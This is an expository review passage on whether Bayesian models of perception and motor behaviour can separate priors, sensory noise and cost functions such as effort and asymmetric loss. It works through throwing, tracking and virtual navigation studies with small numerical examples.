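Changing the prior separated the two people well in the Gaussian model, but two ranges were not enough for Acerbi, Ma and Vijayakumar, who had many more parameters to estimate. An experiment that is enough to identify four parameters may not be enough to identify thirty, and their models had between 26 and 41 across their analyses. The observer's prior could take almost any smooth shape, and they also had to fit the shape of the sensory noise, the shape of the cost function and the lapse rate.

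The exact-hit design performed poorly, which is more surprising because rewarding precision seems like good practice. The simulated responses gave little information about how sharply the cost rose around a perfect hit, and when the true cost function was narrow, this uncertainty led to a poor estimate of the prior. For the same reason, Acerbi, Ma and Vijayakumar suggest that claims about people's cost functions in interval timing, including the conclusion that people minimise squared error, need independent checks.

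The fits worked better for speed than for timing. Earlier researchers had inferred from people's judgements of moving patterns that people expect most things to move slowly, with occasional fast exceptions. In the simulation, the fits recovered the shape of this prior well, even when the observer was allowed to be wrong about their own sensory noise. A likely reason is that the speed experiment used patterns at high and low contrast. Lowering the contrast increases sensory noise, so the design had two noise levels and one prior, whereas the timing design had a different prior for each range. However, people in the original speed experiment chose which of two patterns was faster, while the simulation used direct estimates of speed. It was largely unknown whether such choices identify the prior as well as estimates do.

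### The charge of telling just-so stories

If different changes to the prior, the likelihood and the cost function can produce the same behaviour, a researcher who is free to choose all three after seeing the data can make almost any behaviour look optimal. Matt Jones and Bradley Love raised this kind of objection in 2011, and Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis developed it in a 2012 paper on Bayesian "just-so stories". The phrase comes from Rudyard Kipling's tales, which explain features such as the leopard's spots after the fact without making predictions.

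Reviewers were still raising the objection when Acerbi, Ma and Vijayakumar submitted their paper to NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference that publishes its reviewers' reports. One reviewer described identifiability as a major drawback that had held back the Bayesian framework, citing both critiques and noting that Bowers and Davis had specifically discussed speed perception. Another asked whether the method would detect that an observer had no preference for slow speeds. This is a good test of a just-so story, because a method that finds a slow-speed prior in everyone gives no evidence that any particular observer has one. Acerbi, Ma and Vijayakumar replied that they had simulated an observer with a flat prior and recovered a flat prior.

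A third reviewer objected that the parameters are identifiable only because of the model's mathematical assumptions, and that the model could not firmly establish whether a real person's errors came from the senses, the decision or the response. The reply was that the method could be used to search for experiments that separate these sources, if any exist. Such experiments do exist in the Gaussian model, as the blurred flashes show. But the objection still applies to real people, whose noise may not be Gaussian and who may not adjust to it optimally.

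The best answer to the critics is to change one part of the task and check that only the matching part of the model changes. Acerbi, Wolpert and Vijayakumar tested the cost function this way. After each response, people saw a bar showing their error. For some people the display was lopsided, so that errors in one direction looked worse than equal errors in the other. The lopsided cost function best explained the responses of seven out of ten people who saw this display. With an ordinary display, the ordinary cost function best explained the responses of four people out of six, and the lopsided one was best for none. If the cost function only improved the fit, we would not expect it to change with the display.

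The researchers did the same with the prior. In one condition, a 675-millisecond interval appeared on seven trials out of twelve, and the five other intervals made up the rest. Responses became shorter overall, and those to nearby intervals moved further towards 675 milliseconds. To limit their freedom in modelling, the researchers also chose from a short list of priors and cost functions with no adjustable parameters, and fitted only the amounts of sensory and motor noise.

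Later the researchers relaxed this restriction and let the prior take any smooth shape. The inferred priors matched the true distributions in mean, spread and skew, but their tails were too heavy. Perhaps people allow for surprises, or perhaps the inferred prior was compensating for an error elsewhere in the model, as the critics would suspect. The heavy tails remained when the researchers accounted for occasional careless responses, one possible source of such an error. They could not rule out every other explanation this way.

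Separate tasks can further limit a model's freedom. *Distilling noise characteristics and prior expectations in multisensory causal inference* describes an experiment in which people located sounds and lights, presented alone and together. The researchers used the single-sense tasks to narrow down the noise and the priors before modelling how people combine the two senses. A model with parts fixed in advance can fail in the combined task, so success there is stronger evidence for the model.

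### Same behaviour, different beliefs

Jazayeri and Shadlen noted in 2010 that the brain might not store a prior, and even a perfect fit would not settle the question. With enough practice, a person could learn by trial and error a direct rule for turning each measurement into a response. It would be the same rule a Bayesian would compute, but the person would have learned it without separate beliefs about the intervals and about how much different errors matter.

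In *Validating model-based Bayesian integration using prior–cost metamers*, Sohn and Jazayeri (2021) used the trade-off between priors and costs to test this idea. In the study of colour, metamers are lights that differ physically but look the same. Similarly, two different pairs of prior and cost function are metamers if the same responses are optimal under both. Sohn and Jazayeri switched people from one pair to its metamer and looked for a change in their behaviour.

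Suppose the intervals average 800 milliseconds, the best response is the true interval, and a person gives the measurement a weight of one half. Under squared-error loss, the best rule is to respond at 0.5·m + 400, where m is the measurement in milliseconds. The experimenter then lowers the average to 760 milliseconds and changes the feedback so that the best response is 20 milliseconds longer than the true interval. For any given measurement, the lower average shortens the response by 20 milliseconds and the new feedback lengthens it by 20, so the best rule is still 0.5·m + 400.

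Someone who learned the rule by trial and error should keep using it, because they have nothing to gain by changing it. But someone with a separate prior and cost function now has outdated beliefs about both the average and the feedback. If they notice the new average first, their responses will become up to 20 milliseconds shorter, then recover as they learn the new feedback. If they learn the feedback first, their responses will become longer, then recover. Either way, they temporarily leave the best rule, which would make sense only if they are learning the prior and the cost function separately.

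Sohn and Jazayeri ran the test on two tasks that researchers had traditionally explained in Bayesian terms: interval timing and visuomotor rotation, in which a cursor moves at an angle to the hand and people learn to compensate. In the timing task, people were sensitive to the switch in the way expected if they represent priors and costs separately. In the rotation task they were not, which suggests that they had learned the best response without learning the prior and cost that made it best.

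The timing result is the stronger of the two, because a trial-and-error learner has no reason to drift away from a rule that still works. A systematic departure and return is therefore hard to explain without separate beliefs. Steady behaviour has more than one explanation. In the made-up example, a person who updated both beliefs at the same pace would, halfway through, be using an average of 780 milliseconds and a correction of 10 milliseconds, and 0.5 × 780 + 10 is still 400. The two changes would cancel throughout, so the person would look just like someone who had learned only the rule. An experimenter could check for this by announcing the new feedback and leaving people to discover the new average. People with separate beliefs should then lengthen their responses at once, and shorten them again as they learn the average.

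## Throwing and pushing too short: a low expectation or a dislike of effort

Sohn and Jazayeri could switch people between matching pairs of priors and costs because they set both themselves. When someone tosses a bean bag at a mark and it lands short, the researcher may know neither the thrower's prior nor their costs. The thrower may have expected a nearer mark, as in the coin toss. Or they may have judged the distance well but wanted to save effort, or they may mind landing too far more than landing too near. Any of these would shorten the average throw. According to *The role of differential delays in integrating transient visual and proprioceptive information*, most studies of where reaches end also report that people stop before the target.

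### Two throwers with the same average throws

To include effort, suppose that the thrower minimises the expected value of

(r − s)² + β·r²

where β is the weight of effort relative to accuracy, and r and s are again the throw and the mark. In the Gaussian model, setting the derivative to zero gives a best aim equal to the posterior mean divided by 1 + β. Over many throws at the same mark,

mean response = [w·s + (1−w)·μ0] / (1+β)

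One thrower expects marks at about 10 feet, gives the measurement a weight of 0.8, and dislikes effort, with β = 0.25. Another expects marks at about 4.44 feet, gives the measurement a weight of 0.64, and does not mind effort. For both, the line relating the average throw to the distance of the mark has a slope of 0.64 and an intercept of 1.6 feet. When the mark is at 14 feet, both throw 10.56 feet on average. In the coin toss, a second mark separated a low expectation from a wish to land a fixed distance short, but it cannot separate these two throwers because their lines coincide at every distance.

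Now suppose the experimenter makes the mark blurrier, so that both throwers rely more on their priors and both slopes fall to 0.4. The effort-averse thrower's weight on the measurement is then 0.5, and the other's is 0.4. Their intercepts differ:

| Thrower | Average throw, clear mark | Average throw, blurred mark | Where the two lines cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expects 10 feet, β = 0.25 | 0.64·s + 1.6 | 0.4·s + 4.0 | Mark at 10, throw of 8 |
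| Expects 4.44 feet, β = 0 | 0.64·s + 1.6 | 0.4·s + 2.67 | Mark at 4.44, throw of 4.44 |

The researcher can find both unknowns from the last column. When a mark lies where the thrower expects it, the measurement and the prior agree on average, so blur does not change the average throw. The lines for different levels of blur therefore cross at s = μ0. Any shortfall at that point must come from the cost, because the prior does not shift the average throw there. The effort-averse thrower throws 8 feet when the mark is at 10, and 10/8 = 1.25, so β is 0.25.

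The same calculation works without a graph, because the formula for the mean response implies

intercept = μ0/(1+β) − μ0·slope

For the effort-averse thrower, the intercept rises by 2.4 as the slope falls by 0.24, so μ0 is 2.4/0.24 = 10. The researcher needs to know only that the blur didn't change the prior or the dislike of effort, not how much noise it added. If the scatter is a foot or two, a few dozen blurred throws should be enough to detect the 1.33-foot gap between the two blurred lines.

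### Minding an overshoot more than an undershoot

A dislike of effort is easy to confuse with a lopsided cost function, which can also make people aim short. If squared overshoots count three times as much as squared undershoots, the best aim in the Gaussian model is about 0.44 standard deviations short of the posterior mean. This standard deviation combines the thrower's uncertainty about the mark with their motor noise, so the best aim is even shorter when the mark is blurred.

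Suppose someone expects marks at 7 feet (σ0 = 3), has motor noise of 1.1 feet, does not mind effort, and weights overshoots in this way. If they give a clear mark a weight of 0.64, their average throw is again 0.64·s + 1.6. When blur lowers the slope to 0.4, their intercept rises to 3.08 feet. A researcher who considers only effort would infer a prior mean of 6.2 feet and a β of 0.11, and both are wrong. A third level of blur would hardly expose the mistake, because at a slope of 0.2 the true intercept is 4.34 feet and the researcher's model predicts 4.31.

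A very clear mark is more useful. With β = 0.11 and almost no sensory noise, throws would land 1.4 feet short of a mark at 14 feet and 0.6 feet short of a mark at 6 feet. The person who dislikes overshooting would land about half a foot short of both. However, this test depends on motor noise staying constant, because if longer throws scatter more, that person's margin also grows with distance and again looks like a dislike of effort.

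Another way to separate the two explanations is to vary the effort needed to correct an overshoot. In *Energy minimization within target-directed aiming*, Roberts (2020) had 16 people move a finger quickly up or down a screen to a target 16 cm away. To correct an overshoot on the way down, a person has to lift the hand against gravity, while gravity helps them correct one on the way up. People undershot more when they moved down. A simple dislike of effort would, if anything, predict the opposite, because the first movement is harder going up. A prior over distances does not explain the difference either, unless people expected nearer targets below than above. The results only partly support the idea that people undershoot because an overshoot takes more effort to correct than an undershoot, since Roberts expected the difference between up and down to disappear with large targets, which people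 seldom miss, and it did not.

### A network that stands in for the thrower

These calculations are short because the model is Gaussian and the cost functions are simple. Most other cost functions have no formula for the best aim, so Straub and colleagues use a neural network to supply it. They call the approach amortised because it does the heavy computation once, in training, and every later use draws on the trained network.

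The network takes a measurement and a full set of parameters (the prior, the sensory noise, the motor noise, and any weight in the cost function) and outputs an aim. At each training step, the computer picks parameters and measurements at random and gets the network's aims. For each aim, it draws 128 possible states of the world from the posterior and 128 motor errors, and averages the cost over them. It then adjusts the network slightly to lower that average. Training doesn't require correct answers, because the thrower's own cost function is the training signal. After 500,000 steps, which took about ten minutes, the network's aims were close to optimal across a wide range of parameters.

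The researcher then puts the network into the statistical model in place of the optimal actor. Because the network is differentiable, the computer can calculate how a small change in any parameter would change the predicted responses, and use this to search efficiently for parameter values that fit the data. Drawing 20,000 samples from the posterior over a person's parameters took ten seconds for a data set of 60 trials. For ordinary squared error, where an exact formula exists, parameter estimates for 100 simulated people were as accurate with the network as with the formula.

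Estimates of the prior mean got worse when the cost function was also unknown. The simulated people had prior means between 2 and 5. When the cost was ordinary squared error, the typical error in the estimate was about 0.3. It rose to about 0.6 when the fit also had to estimate how lopsided the cost was, and to about 0.9 when it had to estimate the weight of effort instead. The estimates were correlated, because parameter sets with a lower prior mean and a weaker cost fitted about as well as sets with a higher prior mean and a stronger cost. The exact formula for effort gave almost the same error as the network, so the error comes from the model rather than the approximation. This is an instance of the trade-off between prior, likelihood and cost that Acerbi and colleagues described.

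To simulate the remedy, Straub and colleagues gave an actor a prior centred on 1.5 and a small dislike of effort (β of about 0.11 in the notation used here), and ran 45 trials at each of two levels of sensory noise. These correspond to weights of 0.8 and 0.5 on the measurement, as they do for the effort-averse thrower. Fitting the model gave good estimates of both the prior mean and the dislike of effort. With 90 trials at only one of the levels, the estimates were less certain and more strongly correlated.

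In the log-normal model, this amount of effort multiplies every response by 0.9. When the measurement has a weight of 0.8, lowering the prior from 1.5 to 0.89 has the same effect. When the weight is 0.5, the prior only has to fall to about 1.2, so no single prior can replace effort at both weights.

### Bean bags, pucks and forces

Real data were less clear. Straub and colleagues present one participant from each of three earlier experiments and fit seven candidate cost functions to each. In one experiment, people threw bean bags at targets 3 to 11 feet away. The participant threw too far at near targets and too short at far ones. A lopsided cost function had a slight advantage, but the inferred prior mean was close to the true average distance under all seven, so the case for the prior is fairly secure.

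In the force experiment, people pushed on a handle to produce forces between 10 and 160 newtons, and the participant whose responses were modelled was quite accurate. An absolute-error cost with an added effort term fitted best, whereas the comparison of cost functions was inconclusive for the puck participant. However, the inferred prior mean varied greatly from one cost function to another. Accurate responses do not rule out a biased prior or a dislike of effort, because a high expectation can offset a dislike of effort.

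An earlier analysis of the puck data gave a more definite answer. Neupärtl, Tatai and Rothkopf (2020) collected the data for *Intuitive physical reasoning about objects’ masses transfers to a visuomotor decision task*, to find out whether people use Newtonian physics when they slide an object. They compared three cost functions and preferred squared error, which left the smallest systematic errors in the predicted button presses and implied beliefs about the pucks' masses that were closest to the true masses. The second result supports squared error only if people knew the masses, which is an assumption about belief. None of the three cost functions included effort or treated overshoots and undershoots differently, so the comparison could not have favoured one that did.

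One participant may provide too little data. *Revisiting Cost Functions in Sensorimotor Decision-Making* (Niehues, Straub and Rothkopf, 2025) therefore fits everyone in a task together, allowing individuals to differ around a shared average. It also adds two data sets, in which people reproduced time intervals and distances they had cycled. A lopsided cost fitted better than squared error in all five tasks, and in four of them the best cost included effort. For the pucks, though, the estimated weight of effort was close to zero. *People's cost functions in sensorimotor decision-making reveal complex effort costs* (Niehues, Straub and Rothkopf, 2026) reports the same pattern across a variety of published data sets, where the best cost was always lopsided and usually included effort.

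This is good evidence against squared error as a default, which Kording and Wolpert's pointing experiment had already raised doubts about. In the 2025 analysis, Niehues and colleagues compared the models by estimating how well each would predict new responses, so a more flexible cost function gets no advantage merely from having an extra parameter. The evidence that people dislike overshooting is less direct. All the models in that analysis assume that people perceive magnitudes on a logarithmic scale, which Niehues and colleagues list as a limitation. If that assumption is wrong for some task, a lopsided cost function could be compensating for the error rather than reflecting a dislike of overshooting.

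In most tasks the inferred priors were close to the true distributions, which is reassuring because a fit that had mistaken cost for belief would probably have produced priors in the wrong place. In the force task, however, the inferred priors were systematically too high, and the group estimates of prior mean and effort were wide. High expectations lengthen responses and effort shortens them, so this pattern is expected if the fit can offset a higher prior mean with a higher effort cost. Niehues and colleagues suggest adding several levels of sensory noise to separate the two.

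### How much several noise levels can recover

All these fits assume a particular shape for the prior. Wei and Hahn (2024) reported in *The Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perceptual Decision* that using several noise levels can separate the prior from the cost without such an assumption. The preprint *Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Cognition* followed in 2025, and Hahn, Wang and Wei (2026) published the full theorem in *Identifiability of Bayesian models of perception*.

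The observer turns a one-dimensional stimulus s into a measurement m = F(s) + noise, where the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. The function F describes how the senses stretch or compress the stimulus scale. Where F is steep, people can tell similar stimuli apart. The usual measure of this sensitivity is the Fisher information, J(s) = F′(s)²/σ². The observer's loss is the size of the error raised to a power p, so p = 2 gives squared error and p = 1 gives absolute error. When p = 0, only exact hits matter.

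With one low level of noise and enough trials, the responses reveal F whatever the cost. They also reveal the prior, provided the researcher knows p. If p is unknown, an observer with power p1 and prior₁ is indistinguishable from one with power p2 and

prior₂(s) ∝ prior₁(s) · J(s)^((p2 − p1)/4)

(For exact hits, the formula needs −1 in place of 0.) People see vertical and horizontal lines more precisely than slanted ones. Suppose J is four times as high for vertical lines as for slanted ones. If a researcher assumes p = 4 when the true value is 2, the inferred prior will overstate how common the person believes vertical lines are, relative to slanted ones, by a factor of two. If J is the same everywhere, as in the Gaussian coin toss, the factor is constant and the inferred prior is correct, but p cannot be inferred.

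The theorem for two noise levels has the following conditions:

- The stimulus lies on a circle or in a bounded interval.
- The prior and the slope of F are smooth (five times continuously differentiable) and never zero.
- The power p belongs to a known finite list chosen from 0, 1, 2, 4, 6 and so on.
- The two noise levels are different and both small, and F is the same at both.
- The researcher has enough data to know the distribution of responses to every stimulus at both levels.

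Under these conditions, the responses determine F, the prior and p for all but an exceptional set of observers. The errors in F and the prior shrink with the square of the larger noise level, and p is exactly right once the noise is small enough. The researcher need not know either noise level in advance. Symmetric motor noise and occasional random guesses do not change the result.

To a first approximation, the bias is proportional to σ² for every matching pair of prior and cost. Two noise levels help distinguish the pairs because each departs from that proportion differently as the noise increases. These departures are small, which may be why the simulations needed thousands of trials. Adding noise levels often helped more than adding trials. In the simulations, going from one level to four could help more than doubling the number of trials.

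Hahn and colleagues found the same in an older experiment in which people reproduced the orientation of patterns shown for between 20 and 1,000 milliseconds. With 2,000 trials at one duration, the log-likelihoods for the best and worst values of p usually differed by less than 5, but the gap could exceed 20 when the same number of trials was split between two very different durations. Across the full set of nearly 10,000 trials, the best fit had a nearly flat prior and a high p, such as 8, which penalises large errors far more than squared error does.

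The exceptional observers are rare in a mathematical sense, because a prior and an F chosen independently at random would almost never produce one. They are not rare in this literature. They include observers with a logarithmic F and a log-normal prior, which is the model Straub and colleagues use. Leaving out motor noise, the best response in that model is

ln a* = w·ln m + (1−w)·(ln μ0 + c·σ0²)

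where μ0 is the median of the prior, and c is ½ for squared error, 0 for absolute error and −1 for exact hits. A different cost changes c, but a different μ0 can cancel the change, and blur alters only w. The two are therefore confused at every noise level. With σ0 = 0.2, someone who minimises squared error and has a prior median of 10 feet responds just like someone who minimises absolute error and has a median of 10.2, or someone who cares only about exact hits and has a median of 10.6. The ambiguity is small if the prior is this narrow, but it grows with σ0².

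Effort adds a term, −ln(1+β), outside the brackets. Blur does not change this term, so two noise levels could separate effort from the prior in the simulation by Straub and colleagues, even though the same two levels could not have identified p.

Hahn and colleagues confirmed the difficulty using Remington and colleagues' data on how people reproduce intervals. Every cost function fitted about equally well. Simulating four noise levels did not identify the cost function either, until the simulated people had also adapted to a prior with two peaks. Researchers studying magnitudes may therefore have to vary both the noise and the distribution of stimuli.

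The theorem also assumes that the cost function penalizes overshoots and undershoots equally and ignores effort. Hahn and colleagues leave asymmetric cost functions to future work, but these fitted best in every task that Niehues and colleagues examined. For such functions, researchers have to rely on simulations of the particular experiment.

### If blur changes more than the senses

All of these methods assume that blurring the target affects only the measurement, but people may respond to blur in other ways. In *A margin for error in grasping* (Keefe, Suray and Watt, 2019), 14 people grasped objects with clear or degraded vision. With degraded vision, they opened the hand wider when closing their fingers around an object, but less wide when gripping a U-shaped object from the inside, where opening too wide causes a collision. In a task where errors in both directions were equally likely,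 neither a wider nor a narrower opening would have helped, and the results were again close to those expected from a sensible margin for error.

This change of strategy misleads a researcher whose model has the wrong cost function, as with the thrower who dislikes overshooting. A model with the right one already predicts a wider margin under blur from a fixed dislike of collisions. Reaches are harder to interpret than throws because people can correct them on the way. *Different planning policies for the initial movement velocity* (Onagawa, Mukai and Kudo, 2022) found that people who did not yet know which of two distances they would have to cover started more slowly than the average of their starting speeds for the two. Speeding up later is probably easier than braking. Throws avoid this problem because the thrower cannot adjust a bean bag's speed after releasing it.

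A more serious problem arises if blur changes how much people dislike effort. *Risk-Sensitivity in Bayesian Sensorimotor Integration* (Grau-Moya, Ortega and Braun, 2012) describes a task in which people had to locate a target from noisy feedback and their responses carried a penalty. People shifted towards responses with lower penalties when they were very uncertain, which suggests that they were sensitive to risk.

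Suppose the thrower who expects marks at 10 feet has a β of 0.25 when the mark is clear and 0.5 when it is blurred. The blurred line is then 0.33·s + 3.33. A researcher who assumes that β is constant will calculate a prior mean of 5.65 feet and a β of 0.08, which is lower than either true value. Testing more levels of blur may not reveal the error, because if β keeps rising in step as w falls, reaching 0.75 when w is 0.2, all the lines still cross at one point. Another thrower, with a constant β of 0.08 and a narrower prior around 5.65 feet, would produce the same average throws and the same scatter at every level of blur. Measuring the sensory noise separately would not help, because both throwers could have the same amount.

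The experimenter can check by changing the reward for accuracy at each level of blur. If doubling the reward halves the relative weight of effort, the slope should rise by 4 per cent when β starts at 0.08, 11 per cent when it starts at 0.25 and 20 per cent when it starts at 0.5. The same test separates effort from poor calibration. Someone whose throws land 20 per cent shorter than intended has the same average throws, at every level of blur, as someone with a β of 0.25, but a higher reward would not lengthen the poorly calibrated person's throws. The experimenter would still need to measure sensory noise at both levels of reward, because people may look more carefully when accuracy pays more, and that also raises the slope.

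## Tracking a moving target and walking to a remembered place

Someone following a moving dot with a computer mouse can keep correcting errors, unlike someone who has already thrown a bean bag, and each correction changes the gap that the next one has to close. Tracking gives the researcher far more data than throwing, often 60 cursor positions a second, but delay and caution can look like poor eyesight. A cursor may trail behind the dot because the person sees the dot badly, or because they see it well but would rather not chase it.

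### Two reasons to trail behind a dot

A tracker has to estimate where the dot is and then decide how far to move. The standard model of the estimate is the Kalman filter, which applies Bayes' rule over and over. The posterior from one moment, widened to allow for the dot's movement since then, becomes the prior for the next. If the dot wanders at random and all the noise is Gaussian,

new estimate = old estimate + K·(m − old estimate)

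where m is the latest measurement. The gain, K, does the job that the weight w did in the coin toss. After a few steps it settles at a value that depends only on how the sensory noise, σ, compares with the dot's typical movement per step, q:

σ²/q² = (1 − K)/K²

The standard model of the movement is the linear-quadratic controller. It minimises the squared gap between dot and cursor plus r times the squared movement, added up over time, so r is the weight of effort. The best movement is always the same fraction, L, of the estimated gap, and

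r = (1 − L)/L²

The two formulas have the same form, so sensory noise and dislike of effort can have the same effect on tracking. Suppose a dot moves about 1 mm per step. One person has a sensory noise of 1.4 mm, a steady hand and no dislike of effort, so K is one half and the cursor goes straight to the estimate. Another person sees perfectly but dislikes effort, with r = 2, so L is one half. If the dot jumps 10 mm, both are on average 5 mm behind after one step, then 2.5 mm, then 1.25 mm. The first person's cursor also jitters, because half of each error in seeing the dot reaches the cursor. If the second person's hand is unsteady enough to add the same jitter (a standard deviation of 0.7 mm per step), the two people's cursor paths have exactly the same distribution.

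We can tell the two people apart by making the dot move faster. The first person should then trust each new measurement more, because the old estimate goes out of date sooner. The second person's best fraction does not depend on how the dot moves.

| Person | Share of the gap closed per step when the dot moves 1 mm | Share when the dot moves 2 mm |
|---|---|---|
| Sees poorly, does not mind effort | 0.50 | 0.73 |
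| Sees perfectly, dislikes effort | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Sees well, believes the dot always moves 0.5 mm | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The third person has a mistaken internal model, a wrong belief about how the world moves or responds. They see twice as well as the first person but think the dot moves half as far as it does. Their gain is the same as the first person's, because it depends only on the ratio of the movement they expect to their visual error. If they fail to notice that the dot has sped up, they go on behaving like the person who dislikes effort. Raising the reward for accuracy should distinguish those two, as it would with the bean bags.

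In inverse optimal control, the researcher looks for the noise, costs and beliefs that make the observed path most probable. This is harder than for single throws because each position of the cursor depends on all the earlier ones. But the dot, the cursor and the person's estimate together form a system in which each step depends only on the one before. The researcher can therefore run a second filter, which updates a probability distribution over what the person currently believes whenever the cursor moves.

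### Three people following a blob

Bonnen and colleagues introduced a tracking task in 2015 as a quick way to measure how well people see. Traditional tests take hundreds of trials with two possible answers each, and people find them tedious. Bonnen and colleagues instead had people follow a wandering blob with a mouse, and used a Kalman filter to estimate sensory noise from their tracking. These estimates rose and fell with those from a forced-choice test on the same blobs but were much larger.

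Straub and Rothkopf (2022), in *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics*, suspected that the filter was counting delay and unsteady hands as poor eyesight. They compared four models, each containing the one before it as a special case:

| Model | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Kalman filter | Sensory noise in seeing the target; the cursor simply stands for the estimate |
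| Optimal actor | Also motor noise, and noise in seeing one's own cursor |
| Bounded actor | Also a cost for moving |
| Subjective actor | Also the person's own beliefs about how the target moves, including whether it tends to keep its velocity |

Straub and Rothkopf first tested the models on simulated people. With two minutes of tracking data from the fullest model, the 95 per cent interval for sensory noise ran, on average, from 0.8 to 1.3 times the true value. With 800 forced-choice trials, which take about 20 minutes, the range is 0.6 to 1.6. They then simulated people who disliked moving and had unsteady hands, and fitted all four models to each. The two models without a movement cost overestimated the sensory noise, and the Kalman filter, which also lacks motor noise, overestimated it more. In the model comparison, the model that had generated the data came first every time.

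They then reanalysed tracking data from three people in the earlier experiments, who followed blobs at six levels of contrast. In the five higher-contrast conditions, the Kalman filter's estimate of sensory noise averaged 3.46 times the forced-choice value, and the subjective actor's averaged 2.39 times. Adding movement, effort and belief removed a little under half of the excess. The subjective actor also reproduced the timing of people's responses better. Its simulated patterns of delay had a correlation of 0.86 with the real ones, compared with 0.61 for the Kalman filter.

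The fitted model implied that two of the three participants believed the blob tended to keep moving in the same direction, which it did not. This belief would explain why a tracker sometimes overshoots. But nobody asked the participants what they believed, and the hand's momentum, which the model does not include, might cause similar overshooting.

A factor of 2.39 is still a large gap. Straub and Rothkopf point out that traditional tests also disagree with one another, because comparing two stimuli in succession draws on memory, while comparing them side by side draws on spatial attention. It is therefore unclear which estimate is a person's true sensory noise, but this doesn't show that the differences between tests are large enough to explain the gap.

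At the lowest contrast the estimates were worse, at 5.87 times the forced-choice value for the Kalman filter and 4.40 times for the subjective actor. The fits did not show this error with simulated people, so the cause is probably something that real people do and the models leave out. Straub and Rothkopf suggest that people may give up following a blob they can barely see, even though they could still locate it. They also note that the visual system pools information over a longer time when contrast is low.

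Giving up would bias the fit in a predictable way, because the models assume that the cost of moving is the same at every contrast. In the simple example above, if a person lost interest and closed a third of the gap instead of half, a researcher using only the Kalman filter would infer 1.7 times as much sensory noise. Paying people more for accuracy at the lowest contrast would be a useful check, since someone who had given up should start trying again.

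Other data sets offer a stronger test because the target's movement varied. Three people followed a target with a finger at five different sizes of random movement. The subjective actor model fitted two of the people best, and the bounded actor model, which assumes the person knows how the target moves, fitted the third best. When Straub and Rothkopf fitted the models to four of the sizes and predicted the fifth, the subjective actor model gave the best predictions and the most consistent estimates of sensory noise. Consistency matters because a person's eyesight should not change with the target's movement, whereas a noise estimate that also reflected the person's caution probably would.

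### When the noise depends on the action

In the models so far, the best way to move does not depend on the noise, and the best way to estimate does not depend on the costs. Engineers call this the separation principle. It does not hold for real limbs. Larger movements are noisier, so a careful person has a reason to move less besides saving effort.

One step of tracking shows the problem. If a movement of size u adds noise with a standard deviation of k·u, the expected squared miss for a gap g is

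(g − u)² + k²u²

The second term has the same form as an effort cost with weight k². A person with k = 0.5 and a person with a steady hand and an effort weight of 0.25 should both close 80 per cent of the gap. A researcher who assumes that noise is constant will mistake the first person's caution for an aversion to effort.

Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf (2021), in *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics of the Human Sensorimotor System*, built this kind of noise into the inverse problem. They simulated reaches and tried to recover the costs of effort, final velocity and final acceleration. The typical error, on a logarithmic scale, was 0.027 with the right noise model and 1.766 when the fit left out the noise that grows with movement. Even when they gave the simpler model the correct average amount of noise, which a researcher would not normally know, the error was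 0.702.

Schultheis and colleagues also fitted the model to a monkey's reaches, and simulations with the fitted costs looked much like the real movements. This is weaker support than the tests on simulated data, because nobody knows the monkey's true costs. They also took the noise levels as given and inferred only the costs, so their results show how badly a wrong noise model distorts the inferred costs, but don't show that one set of reaches can reveal both the noise and the costs. The researcher's instruments add further error, and according to *Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), inverse optimal control is still highly sensitive to measurement noise and modelling errors in recordings of human motion.

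An action can also change how much the agent will know. Imagine someone crossing a dark room who first walks towards a lamp, away from the door, and then turns back to the door. They may like the light, or they may have needed it to find out where they were. In *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems*, Straub, Koeppl and colleagues (2023) simulated an agent that needed light to locate itself. The noise in its sense of location grew in proportion to its distance from the light, and it had no preference for the light itself. They applied two methods to 100 of its paths. With their own method, which tracks what the agent believes, they attributed the detour to uncertainty. With an established method that doesn't model the agent's senses, the detour was attributed to a preference for being near the light.

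The new method does not need a record of the agent's motor commands. It also handles tasks in which the world responds nonlinearly, by treating each short stretch of the path as if it were linear. In simulated arm reaches, its median error was 11 per cent of the true value, against 93 per cent for the older method. In a simulated navigation task, the errors were 31 and 199 per cent. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because its model of the agent matched the simulation and the older method's did not. Straub, Koeppl and colleagues warn that the new method will probably be inaccurate when an agent is undecided between two quite different beliefs, and that several explanations may fit equally well when there are many parameters. With a real walker, an experimenter could also light the whole room, and someone who only wanted to know where they were would then go straight to the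 door.

*Frugal inference for control* makes noise and value even harder to tell apart. Besides penalties for error and effort, its model includes a penalty for each bit of information that the agent's belief carries about the world. The agent may therefore settle for a vague belief when the gain from a more precise one is smaller than the added penalty. Fitting a model without this penalty would make the agent's senses look poor, although the vagueness is partly a choice and should shrink when accuracy is rewarded more.

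### Steering to a firefly

Much of the work on mistaken internal models uses a virtual game in which a target, the "firefly", flashes on the ground and disappears, and the player steers to the remembered spot with a joystick. The ground consists of small shapes whose apparent motion, called optic flow, shows how fast the player is moving, but each shape disappears too soon to serve as a landmark. *Coding of latent variables in sensory, parietal, and frontal cortices during closed-loop virtual navigation* describes a version for monkeys in which the firefly appears for 300 milliseconds between 1 and 4 metres away, and the animal gets juice for stopping close enough.

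People in such a game usually travelled too far and turned too much, as Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2018) reported in *A Dynamic Bayesian Observer Model Reveals Origins of Bias in Visual Path Integration*. One explanation is a prior that favours slow speeds. A player who underestimates their speed thinks they have covered less ground than they have, and stops late. Another is leaky integration, a kind of forgetting in which the running total of distance fades as the player adds to it. Both produce overshooting, but they respond differently to distance and speed. Here are the overshoots for two made-up players:

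| Player | 2 m at 1 m/s | 4 m at 1 m/s | 4 m at 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underestimates speed by a fifth | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Forgets distance at a rate of 10% a second | 12% | 28% | 12% |

Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues compared the two explanations in a model of a player who maximises expected reward, and the slow-speed prior explained people's errors better. The model also predicted that the bias would reverse on long routes, which a further experiment confirmed. The reversal occurs because players become less certain of their position the further they go, so stopping a little early, while they are still fairly certain, can increase their expected reward. For a small target, a player whose uncertainty is 30 per cent of the distance covered does best to stop when they think they are about 8 per cent short. If the uncertainty is 60 per cent, they do best to stop when they think they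 are about 22 per cent short. A player who also underestimates speed by a fifth would overshoot by 15 per cent in the first case and undershoot by 2 per cent in the second.

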